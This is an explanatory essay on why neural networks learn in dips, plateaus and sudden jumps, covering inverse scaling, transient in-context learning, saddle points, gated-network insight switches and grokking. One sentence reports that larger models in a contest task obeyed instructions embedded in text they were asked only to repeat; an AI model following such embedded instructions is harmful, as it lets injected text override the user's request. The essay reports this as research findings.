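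| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Negation QA (the beagle task) | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Hindsight Neglect fits the distractor account best. In one question, David plays a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The model must judge whether playing was the right decision. It was not, because he would lose $46.70 on average. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model can match all ten by checking only whether the player won, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer about David. The 8-billion-weight model's score of 20% suggests that it was using the shortcut rather than guessing, while the largest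 model mostly avoided it.

The beagle task is much weaker evidence of a recovery. The largest model did better than the 62-billion-weight one but worse than the smallest, and worse than random guessing. McKenzie and colleagues raise the same objection to two other tasks that Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped. Each curve also has only four points, and the smallest PaLM model had trained on far less text than the others (40 billion tokens, or pieces of words, against 780 billion), so size is not the only difference. Wei and colleagues call the distractor account speculative and did not test it directly.

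The Modus Tollens task shows that a good early score can be misleading. Models must judge whether "John doesn't have a pet" follows from "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". The correct answer is "Yes", as it is for every question in the set, so a small model biased towards "Yes" can score 100% without any grasp of logic.

In the Redefine task, a prompt might define π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and so are less likely to use the new definition. PaLM's scores on this task fell with each increase in model size.

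When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, with its reasoning written out, the largest PaLM model's score on the beagle task rose from 40% to 89%, and all four sizes scored above 99% on Modus Tollens. A trend across model sizes can therefore reflect the prompt as well as the models' abilities.

On another contest task, performance improved with model size at first and then got worse. Models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, but larger models began to follow those instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got every Hindsight Neglect question right but did worse than all the GPT-3 models on Memo Trap, which asks for an unfamiliar ending to a famous phrase. GPT-4 is the newest model in either paper, so these results only cover models up to 2023.

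### An ability that fades while the loss improves

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers could lose this ability after acquiring it, although many researchers had assumed it would last.

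Their 12-layer network received eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth that it had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters in its weights. Both strategies gave the right answer during training. To find out which one the network was using, the researchers tested it on sequences of two characters to which they had randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help on this test, so only a network that uses the labels in the sequence can do better than 50%.

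Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues with the same settings showed no decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline in accuracy.

The researchers suspected that the two strategies, memorisation and in-context learning, were competing for limited room inside the network. In wider networks, which have more room, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. Width might simply have helped in-context learning directly, so the researchers also trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies. Width consistently helped memorisation but not in-context learning, so reduced competition is the more likely explanation.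 Regularisation also stopped the decline over the periods tested, provided the penalty was not too strong. It helped when applied only to the layers that probably store memorised facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers, which look up earlier items in the sequence. When regularisation stopped the decline, the network memorised little or nothing.

Competition explains why the ability fades, but not why it appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a simpler two-layer network and a prompt of two labelled characters. They swapped the two labels to see whether the network would follow the prompt or its memory. It followed the prompt early in training and its memory later. By then, however, it did barely better than chance if the correct label was missing from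 the prompt. The final strategy was therefore a hybrid, in which the network's memory determined which label it copied from the prompt.

The same second layer did the copying in both strategies. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved much as before, except for ones from the very start of training. The change of strategy came from the first layer. In-context learning could not develop quickly on its own in this network and depended on the slow growth of the hybrid strategy that eventually replaced it. The researchers also made in-context learning last by using the same picture of a character in the prompt and in the question.

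Neither paper tests large language models. Singh and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may delay the effect, because in their experiments the ability lasted longer when there were many categories or when some were much rarer than others. Developers could miss such a gradual decline if they watched only the training loss.

### How much do these curves have in common with "goed"?

The past-tense networks also got worse at irregular verbs while their overall performance improved. In all these cases, the training loss is a poor guide to the performance that dips, although the causes of the dips have less in common.

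*Double descent in human learning* (2023) compares "goed" with the kind of double descent in which extra data hurts, because children begin to make the error only after they have heard more words. The similarity is mostly in the shape of the curve, where performance gets worse before it improves. The article notes that children usually get worse only on some items, whereas double descent affects test error as a whole. The errors are also of opposite kinds. A child who says "goed" applies the general pattern to an exception, while a network at the peak distorts the general pattern to fit individual examples, including wrong ones. The network's error on the training data does not rise, whereas the past-tense networks got worse at verbs they were still being trained on.

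Inverse scaling has more in common with the verbs. In Memo Trap, models are prompted for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", but larger models tend to favor "fonder". They follow a familiar pattern where an exception is needed, much as "goed" follows the "ed" pattern. The smallest PaLM model's perfect score on Modus Tollens resembles the early success of Sabatelli's curve-fitting network, whose crude first approximation happened to suit the exceptions. But the points on the PaLM curve are separate models, so none of them lost a skill and regained it. McKenzie and colleagues also followed some Anthropic models through training, and performance on some tasks got worse as training went on, especially in the larger models.

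The fading of in-context learning probably has the most similar cause, since two ways of answering compete within one network while the training data stay the same. But the ability does not come back, apparently because losing it causes no extra errors during training. When a past-tense network produces "goed", that counts as an error, so training keeps correcting it. In the experiments with handwritten characters, memory and the prompt lead to the same answer during training, so a network that has stopped learning from its prompt is not corrected.

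## Why does learning stall and then jump when every step is small?

A network can train for a long time with hardly any change in its performance and then improve greatly in a short time. Such a plateau appears even in a network with two weights, one training example and a single number to learn, so it doesn't require a hard task or a sudden change in the training data.

### Two weights multiplied together

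Suppose the input is always 1 and the target is a number s. The network multiplies the input by one weight and the result by another, so its output is the product a = w₁w₂ and its loss is ½(s − a)². The slope for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)/τ and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)/τ

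where t is the number of updates and τ is 1 divided by the step size. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, τ is 100 updates. Weights that start equal stay equal, so each is the square root of a, and the product changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

This rate depends on the remaining error, s − a, but also on a itself. Early in training the error is large, but a is so small that almost nothing happens. If s is 1 and a starts at 0.001, the product at first grows 250 times more slowly than it does at the halfway point. Growth slows again near the end because the error runs out. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, give the full S-shaped curve, in which a₀ is the starting value of the product:

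a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A single weight w, by contrast, changes at a rate of (s − w)/τ. This rate depends only on the error, so learning is fastest at the start and has no plateau. In the earlier one-weight example, every update removed 40% of the remaining error. The table compares the outputs when the target is 1.

| Time | One weight, starting at 0.001 | Two weights, product starting at 0.001 | Two weights, product starting at 0.000001 |
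|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2τ | 0.865 | 0.052 | 0.00005 |
| 4τ | 0.982 | 0.749 | 0.003 |
| 6τ | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.140 |
| 8τ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.899 |

If the product starts at 0.001, it reaches half the target after about 3.45τ for s = 1. A stronger target shortens this time, to about 1.33τ for s = 3. Starting a thousand times lower, at 0.000001, doubles the time for s = 1 to about 6.9τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% of the target still takes about 2.2τ. The starting weights therefore affect when the jump happens but not how steep it is.

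During the plateau, the product doubles about every 0.35τ. Over the first 2τ, it grows about fiftyfold, but the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.45.

The plateau comes from multiplying the weights together, not from a limit on what the network can represent, since one weight could produce any output that two can. Multiplying more weights lengthens the plateau. According to the equation Saxe and colleagues derive for deeper networks, three equal weights whose product starts at 0.001 take about 9.1τ to get halfway to a target of 1. If the product starts at 0.000001, they take about 99τ.

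A designer can avoid much of this delay by choosing starting weights whose product is not tiny. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks of up to 100 layers on pictures of handwritten digits. When they started each layer from a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the overall size of the signals passing through it, learning time did not grow with depth.

### The strongest patterns come first

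The two-weight equation also describes much larger networks if their units are linear. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between a network's inputs and its targets into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Saxe and colleagues showed that in a network with one hidden layer, each mode can follow a two-weight curve independently of the others. This holds exactly only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights have a special arrangement, but small random starting weights give similar curves. The time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes before weak ones.

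*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applied this to how children learn categories. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with long periods of little change interrupted by abrupt reorganisations. In an earlier simulation, a non-linear network learned in a similar order. Its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

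A slightly enlarged version of their example shows where the order comes from. The network receives one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and must output its properties. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. If each mode starts at 0.001, the equations give these times:

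| Pattern | Strength | Half learned, with a hidden layer | Half learned, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 1.49τ | 0.69τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because it accounts for more of the data. A network without a hidden layer learns strong and weak distinctions at the same pace.

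Learning in this order can also produce temporary mistakes. The network's output for whether a salmon flies should be 0. But as the network learns what the four items share, and then what the animals share, it treats the salmon increasingly like an average animal, and half of the animals in the data fly. The output rises to about 0.38 after 2.6τ and returns to 0 only as the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. The total loss falls throughout, and the data never change. "Goed" appears and disappears in a similar way, although the salmon error doesn't involve an exception to a rule. Saxe and colleagues connect such errors with the false beliefs that children can hold firmly between one reorganisation and the next.

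The result is less certain to hold for non-linear networks. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared the curves from their formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features, arranged in a five-level family tree. The formula approximated both linear networks and networks with S-shaped units reasonably well, but Saxe and colleagues warned that the match for the S-shaped units was "likely to be problem dependent".

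### Saddle points

When both weights in the small network are zero, both slopes are zero too, because each contains the other weight as a factor. A network that starts exactly there never moves, even though the loss could be lower. With a target of 1, the loss there is 0.5. Setting both weights to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, while setting one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. A point like this, where the slopes are zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, is called a saddle point. The plateau is the time the weights spend near it.

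A larger linear network has many saddle points. At some of them, the weights fit the strongest few modes perfectly and ignore the rest. The learned modes no longer produce error, and the weights for the next mode are still close to zero, so all the slopes are small and training stalls again. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) analyses how training moves from one saddle to the next. Training stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(1/ρ), where ρ is a small number that sets the scale of the starting weights. During this time, the next mode grows without visibly reducing the error. The time taken to move to the next saddle does not depend on ρ, so smaller starting weights make the learning curve look more like a staircase.

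Saxe and colleagues note that these linear networks have no false bottoms, where every direction leads uphill but a better solution exists elsewhere. A stalled network will therefore normally still improve, though it may take a long time. Random variation in the updates helps training leave saddles, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the time spent near them can still make up most of a training run. Someone watching only the loss cannot easily tell whether a network is about to improve or has finished learning.

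### The balance-beam model

Well before this mathematics was available, psychologists had used gradual learning to explain apparent stages in children's thinking. In a task that Inhelder and Piaget devised, a child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre and must say which side will go down. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that about 90% of children over a certain age answered in line with one of four rules:

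- Rule 1 considers only the weights.
- Rule 2 considers distance as well, but only when the weights are equal.
- Rule 3 considers both, but has no reliable answer when one side has more weight and the other has more distance.
- Rule 4 multiplies weight by distance.

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes a network that goes through a similar sequence. It has ten input units for weight and ten for distance, one for each possible value on each side. Nothing in the input indicates that 3 lies between 2 and 4, so the network has to learn the order. Two hidden units receive only weight and two receive only distance. All four feed two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". If the two outputs differ by no more than 0.333, the answer counts as "balance".

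McClelland trained the network by backpropagation in rounds of 100 problems and gave it one of Siegler's 24-question tests after each round. For about the first ten rounds, both outputs stayed near 0.5 on every problem. The network then moved quickly to Rule 1 and stayed there for a while. After a short, unstable period around Rule 2, it settled into Rule 3 and sometimes met the criteria for Rule 4. Over four runs, excluding the opening phase, 85% of the tests fitted one of the rules, although none of the rules had been written into the program.

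Learning stalls and then jumps for the same reason as in the two-weight network. A connection into a hidden unit has little effect on the output while the connections out of that unit are weak, so backpropagation changes it only slightly. As the connections on either side of the unit grow, those on the other side learn faster. In one run, the distance connections had hardly changed by round 20 and were partly organised by round 40, but the network's answers followed Rule 1 at both points.

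This hidden change affected what the network could learn next. McClelland trained it on problems in which weight and distance conflicted. When it started from the connection weights of round 20, its performance worsened towards chance, but from those of round 40 it reached Rule 2 after a single pass through the problems. Siegler had found something similar in children who all used Rule 1. Many eight-year-olds advanced after seeing the outcomes of conflict problems, whereas five-year-olds stayed at Rule 1 or became inconsistent. Younger children who first practised noticing distance could then learn from the same problems. In a related simulation, Jenkins gave a network practice in judging relative distance, after which it could learn from conflict problems from which it had previously learned nothing.

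McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge how much the result depends on their choices. Problems with equal distances on the two sides appeared five or ten times as often in the training list as other problems. They use this bias to represent children's greater experience with weight, which they assume rather than measure. Without it, the network would learn about weight and distance equally fast. The stages are also much less clear without the separate hidden units. The 0.333 threshold probably sharpens the stages too, since the influence of distance can grow for some time before it changes an answer.

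The network also differs from people in that it never fully masters Rule 4, sometimes favours one side of the beam for no reason, and cannot explain its answers, whereas children can often say which cues they are using. The model is good evidence that gradual learning can produce stage-like behaviour, but weaker evidence that it does so in children.

### Other kinds of network

Recent theories extend the account beyond linear networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) treats a network as a collection of interchangeable units. These may be ordinary hidden units, the small pattern detectors of an image network, or the attention heads that make up a transformer's attention layers.

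The theory starts from the fact that a large network can behave like a smaller one. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as one unit. In many networks, a unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero. The best solution for a small network therefore reappears in a larger one as a point where the loss has zero slope, usually a saddle. Training can pass near the best one-unit solution, then near the best two-unit solution, and so on. In this theory, a simple solution is one that needs few units.

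The reason the stages stay separate depends on the type of network. In linear networks, the patterns in the data differ in strength. In a simplified form of attention, the starting weights differ in size, and growth favours whichever head is already ahead. A simple version of such growth is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first grows a hundredfold to reach 1 at time 99, while the second has only roughly doubled, to about 0.0099.

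This leads to different predictions about what a designer can do to shorten the plateaus, and simulations confirmed them:

| Change | Linear network | Simplified attention |
|---|---|---|
| Add more units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Make all patterns equally strong | Only the first plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

The timing in the attention network should also vary more with the random seed, since the seed determines which head starts ahead and by how much.

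Zhang and colleagues prove that the embedded small-network solutions exist in deep networks, but they analyse how training moves between them only in two-layer networks, and partly by informal argument. They assume very small steps and starting weights that already make the network behave like a smaller one. Large random starting weights generally violate the assumption about starting weights and give smooth learning curves. Two-layer networks with tanh units, a common type with an S-shaped response, probably don't follow the pattern in general either. Several deep networks did follow it in simulations.

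In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) try to predict the timing and size of each drop in the loss. They divide the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. During a plateau, the weights of each dormant unit change direction to match the error the active units leave, but grow very slowly. The first unit whose weights reach a certain size becomes active. The active units then reduce the loss together until it stops falling, and the next plateau begins.

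They tested this on four kinds of two-layer network. For the simplest, they proved that the predicted steps match those of gradient descent as the starting weights shrink towards zero. For the others, they compared the predictions with simulations. One network learned addition on a dial with 20 positions, where 15 plus 8 gives 3. Researchers first described grokking in a version of this task. Each number was coded as three waves added together, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order. The theory estimates a minimum wait before the network learns each wave. This minimum is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes it eight times longer, other things being equal.

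These are small networks trained on artificial problems, and Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that learning curves in practice are not always visibly stepped. They suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small jumps at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the reverse in one set of controlled experiments, where many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences and together produced a sharp change in overall performance. The shape of the total curve is therefore poor evidence of whether any single component changed suddenly.

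It is unclear how much of this applies to the networks that companies deploy. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* covers a widely used type of deep network, but it proves results only about the escape from the first saddle and suggests that more saddles follow. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the link between saddles and the specialisation of attention heads has not yet been fully established in realistic transformers.

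*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a plateau between two solutions in a simplified transformer. The main term in the loss is a product of two quantities, which on its own would create a saddle. Much weaker terms also act on those quantities, and they determine how long the plateau lasts. One of these terms involves a weight that no longer matters once training is over, so no one could work out the timing by inspecting only the finished network.

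### A bias toward simple structure

In all these theories, networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. In a common version, networks tend to learn low frequencies first, where frequency means how rapidly the output goes up and down as the input changes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* compares this tendency with the plateaus of deep linear networks. Sabatelli's curve-fitting network may be an example, since it moved towards the smooth sine wave before it properly fitted the exceptional stretch with its abrupt edges.

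But "simple" means different things in different theories. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean needing few units, whereas Saxe and colleagues and Kunin and colleagues derive the order of learning from the strength of each pattern. In the dial-addition experiment, the strongest wave also had the lowest frequency, so the result doesn't show whether strength or frequency determined the order. The theory ranks waves by strength, so a strong high-frequency wave would come before a weak low-frequency one. A designer who knows only that networks learn simple things first cannot yet predict what a particular network will learn first.

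Saddles are probably not the only cause of the bias. *SimBa* (2024) cites evidence that some common network components favour low-frequency patterns, including layers that keep signals at a standard scale and connections that let a signal skip a layer. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work by Valle-Perez and colleagues, who estimated how likely randomly chosen weights that fit the training data perfectly are to produce a given function. The estimates correlated well with how often training arrived at each function. Some of the bias may therefore come from how weights translate into functions, rather than from the path that training takes.

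Learning the simple pattern first does not guarantee that a network will learn the complex one later. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the right answer perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. Scrambling all the complex features left their score at a perfect 1.00, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to about 0.5, the score for guessing. The result held for several types of network, on both artificial data and images. The theory of Kunin and colleagues suggests that this happens because dormant units learn from the error that active ones leave, and a simple feature that predicts every answer leaves almost no error.

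## Can a gradual learner show sudden insight?

Psychologists use the word insight for a solution that arrives all at once, often after a period of getting nowhere. *Insight under the learning lens* (Löwe, 2024) traces research on it back to Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. In one experiment, he fastened a banana out of reach. The chimpanzees all jumped for it, but one, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. Then he stopped in front of a box, tipped it towards the banana, climbed on it and jumped again, this time successfully. Edward Thorndike had earlier put cats in cages with hidden catches and argued from the results that animals learn by trial and error. Köhler objected that the cats could not see how the cages worked.

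Stellan Ohlsson later called being stuck an impasse, and proposed that people escape it by changing how they represent the problem. In the nine-dot problem, for example, they must draw four straight lines through a three-by-three grid of dots without lifting the pencil. They fail as long as they assume the lines will form a symmetrical shape. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate how close they felt to a solution as they worked. The ratings predicted success on algebra problems but not on insight problems, where the answer came without warning.

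Researchers disagree about whether insight requires an impasse. A common test of insight asks people for a word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"), and studies have not found an impasse in people solving it. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) concentrates instead on three features of behaviour: performance improves abruptly, the improvement comes after a delay that varies between people, and only some people show it.

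Many psychologists concluded that insight needs its own mechanism. People often cannot retrace the steps that led them to a solution, and some studies link insight to different brain regions from those involved in gradual learning. Several computer models also include a dedicated mechanism for insight. One by Hélie and Sun has separate modules for explicit and implicit knowledge, and an insight occurs when its internal confidence level crosses a threshold.

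Suddenness alone is poor evidence for a separate mechanism, since even a network that only multiplies two weights together can plateau and then jump. Two such networks with the same starting weights and the same data would jump at the same time, so a gradual account of insight also has to explain why the delay varies between learners and why some never switch.

### A shortcut that nobody mentioned

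Löwe and colleagues showed 99 people clouds of 200 moving dots and asked them to press one of two keys. One key was correct if the dots moved north-west or south-east, and the other if they moved north-east or south-west. Participants had to work out the rule from a happy or sad face shown after each answer. On the easier trials, up to 45% of the dots moved in the same direction. On the hardest, only 5% did, and the rest moved in random directions.

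The dots in each cloud were either orange or purple. For the first 400 trials, colour was unrelated to the correct answer. For the next 400, colour always matched the correct key, though participants were not told this. Anyone who noticed could ignore the motion and find even the hardest trials easy.

Before the change, participants were right 60% and 63% of the time at the two hardest levels and did not improve with practice, so later gains on those trials probably came from using colour rather than from seeing motion better. To identify abrupt switches, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and measured its steepness at the midpoint. They counted a switch as abrupt if this curve was steeper than the curves of all 20 people in a separate group for whom colour never became useful.

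By this standard, 49 of the 99 participants switched abruptly. On average, they did so 130 trials after colour became reliable, but the delay ranged from almost nothing to about 300 trials. Their accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 after it.

The measure agrees only partly with what people reported. In a questionnaire, 57 participants said they had used colour, including 39 of the 49 who switched abruptly. The other ten abrupt switchers did not report using colour, and 18 people reported using it without an abrupt switch. The sample was also selective, because the researchers had excluded another 96 people who scored below 85% on the easier motion trials, although earlier studies without this cut-off found similar switches.

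Participants might have looked for another method only because the feedback or the hardest trials prompted them to. Löwe reports two further experiments that make this less likely. In one, the dots on the hardest trials moved completely at random and participants got no feedback after individual answers, but about a fifth of them still switched abruptly. In the other, the hardest trials began only in the sixth block, and most participants used colour anyway.

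### A network with two gates

The researchers then trained 99 very small networks on a simplified version of the task. Each network receives one number for motion, x_m, and one for colour, x_c. A positive number points to one key and a negative number to the other. The network multiplies each input by a weight w and by a second adjustable number g, called a gate, and adds up the results:

total = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

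The sign of the total determines which key the network chooses. The loss is half the squared difference between the total and the target y, which is +1 or −1, plus a penalty on the gates:

loss = ½(total − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

A gate is really just another weight, so each input has a pair of weights multiplied together. The difference is that only the gate carries a penalty. If e is the remaining error, y − total, the colour weight and colour gate change after each trial by

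Δw_c = α x_c g_c e + noise

Δg_c = α x_c w_c e − αλ sign(g_c) + noise

The step size α is 0.6, the penalty strength λ is 0.07 and the random noise in each update has a standard deviation of 0.05. In the last formula, the penalty depends on the gate's sign and not its size, so it pulls the gate towards zero by 0.6 × 0.07 = 0.042 in each update, however small the gate is.

Löwe and colleagues matched each network to one participant by adjusting the strength of its motion input until the two were about equally accurate before colour became useful. The networks had 800 trials before that point, and the people had 400. When compared with control networks, using the same method as for the people, 46 of the 99 networks switched abruptly, after an average of 175 trials.

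### How a closed gate hides a large weight

While colour is random, it agrees with the correct answer about as often as it disagrees, so its effects on the colour gate largely cancel out and the penalty holds the gate close to zero. The weight has no penalty, and the network's errors hardly change it because their effect is multiplied by the tiny gate. The weight therefore mostly drifts with the noise. Over 800 trials, random steps of this size typically carry it about 0.05 × √800 ≈ 1.4 from where it started.

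On the first trial after colour became reliable, the colour weights averaged 1.2 in size in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in those that would not. The colour gates did not differ between the two groups. The larger weights had almost no effect on the networks' answers. With a typical colour input of 0.22, a weight of 1.2 and a gate of 0.01, colour adds only about 0.003 to the total, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05.

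The drift starts to matter once colour is reliable, because every trial now tends to push the gate in the same direction. Leaving out the noise, the push is 0.6 × 0.22 × w_c × e, and the gate grows only if this exceeds the penalty's pull of 0.042, so w_c × e must be more than about 0.32. If the network's total is zero, the error is 1, so a weight of 1.2 is easily enough and 0.4 is only just enough. With a weight of 0.2, the gate stays shut unless noise later makes the weight larger. This would help to explain why some networks switch late and others not at all.

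Once the gate starts to open, the weight changes faster, which opens the gate further. Around the time of the switch, colour gates averaged 0.2 in the networks that switched and 0.01 in the others. With a weight of 1.2, a gate of 0.2 adds about 0.05 to the total, as much as the noise, so colour begins to affect the answers on hard trials. By the end of training, the colour gates in the networks that switched averaged 0.7, and their motion gates had shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2.

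Löwe and colleagues call what the suppressed weights contain "silent knowledge". The phrase slightly overstates the weights' early advantage, which was due to noise and already existed on the first trial of the new phase, before there was any rule about colour to learn. But learning about colour began soon afterwards. Over the next five trials, the average slope of the loss for the colour gate was 0.05 in the networks that later switched and 0.01 in the others, long before most of the networks that switched changed their answers.

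A designer who watched only the networks' accuracy would have had little warning of which ones were about to switch. Before switching, the future switchers were slightly less accurate than the others on the hardest trials, at 58% compared with 64%. The colour weights predicted switching better, but not perfectly. When the researchers gave 99 new networks the average weights of the earlier switchers and left the gates alone, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

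### Noise and the type of penalty

No network switched abruptly when the updates contained no noise. Adding noise only to the colour weight and gate was enough to produce switches, while adding it only to motion had very little effect. The amount of noise needed is less clear, because Löwe and colleagues report that all networks switched once the noise was above about 0.05, yet fewer than half did in the main experiment, which used that level.

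They also found no difference in accumulated noise between the networks that switched and those that did not, and concluded that momentary fluctuations mattered more. But the figures in Löwe's thesis are averages, in which positive and negative drift cancel out. When colour became reliable, the accumulated noise in the colour weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 among the networks that later switched, compared with 0.5 among the others. This fits with their weights having drifted further in one direction or the other.

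A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later. This fits the rough calculation above, in which doubling λ doubles the weight a network needs to open its gate. The form of the penalty mattered even more. If the loss contains the square of the gate rather than its absolute size, the pull towards zero weakens as the gate shrinks. At a gate of 0.01, the pull is 0.0004 instead of 0.042, so it barely holds the gate shut. The table compares people with the small networks.

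| Learner | Share that switched to colour | Average delay in trials | Final accuracy on the hardest trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.5% | 130 | 82% |
| Networks, absolute penalty | 46.5% | 175 | 79% |
| Networks, squared penalty | 96% | 100 | 97% |
| Networks, no penalty | 99% | 70 | 100% |

Networks with the squared penalty still switched abruptly, but nearly all of them switched, and after similar delays. In networks without a penalty, the change was also more gradual. Both kinds did better at the task than the networks that resembled people. Löwe and colleagues suggest that the absolute penalty might help in more complicated tasks, but they did not test this.

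The claim that only the absolute penalty makes switching selective holds much better for the two-input network than for a larger one with a hidden layer of 48 units. With the absolute penalty, only 18 of 99 of these larger networks (18.2%) switched abruptly. Löwe's thesis gives 51 for the squared penalty and 78 for no penalty, so the squared penalty came closest to the human figure of 49, and even networks without a penalty did not all switch. The absolute penalty still gave a wider spread of delays.

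### What the comparison says about people

The close match between 46 networks and 49 people is weaker evidence than it looks. Löwe and colleagues describe their choice of λ as arbitrary, and a different value would have changed the number of switches. They also chose the step size to match people's average learning speed. Abruptness, variable delay and selectivity all appeared together at one setting, which is more informative. However, networks matched to participants who switched were no more likely to switch than expected by chance, so the model does not predict which people will switch.

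The participants' situation also differed from that of someone working on the nine-dot problem, because they already had a method that worked on most trials and did not know there was anything else to find. Löwe and colleagues compare the delay to an impasse because participants were blind to the better strategy during it. But the participants were not stuck in Ohlsson's sense, and for the first 400 trials there was no better strategy to discover. The experiment is closer to the number reduction task, an established test in which people use a rule they have been taught to work through sequences of digits, and may discover a shortcut they were not told about.

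The model also doesn't explain what an insight feels like. Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour, and state that present-day machines cannot have aha-moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking. The term "insight-like switch" refers only to behaviour, namely an abrupt and delayed change of strategy that occurs in only some learners. The networks show that such a switch doesn't require a separate mechanism, although people may still have one.

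Löwe's thesis includes a first attempt to look for something like the penalty in the brain. Participants napped between two sessions of the dot task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Those who reached N2, a deeper stage of sleep than the initial doze, were more likely to have an insight afterwards. The spectral slope, which measures how steeply the strength of brain activity falls at higher frequencies, helped predict insight even after accounting for sleep stage. Other research has linked this slope to regularization only indirectly, so the finding is weak evidence that a similar penalty operates in people.

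## What happens inside a network before it suddenly generalises?

A network on a plateau usually still has training error to remove. But Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported a network that fitted its training examples almost perfectly and then, long afterwards, began to get new ones right as well. The name comes from a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for very thorough understanding.

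The tasks were tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round. Modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96. In the best-known run, the network had to divide modulo 97. There, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such divisions. The researchers trained the network, a two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 weights, on a random half of them and tested it on the other half.

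Within 1,000 updates, the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly. It barely generalised until about 100,000 updates, and needed almost a million to do as well on the test questions as on the training ones. Most people would have stopped the run long before then. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team discovered this delayed generalisation by accident, when a member went on holiday and forgot to stop the training.

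The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. With a large share, accuracy on the training and test questions rises more or less together. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the share was around 25 to 30%, each 1% of the data they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised in the time they allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

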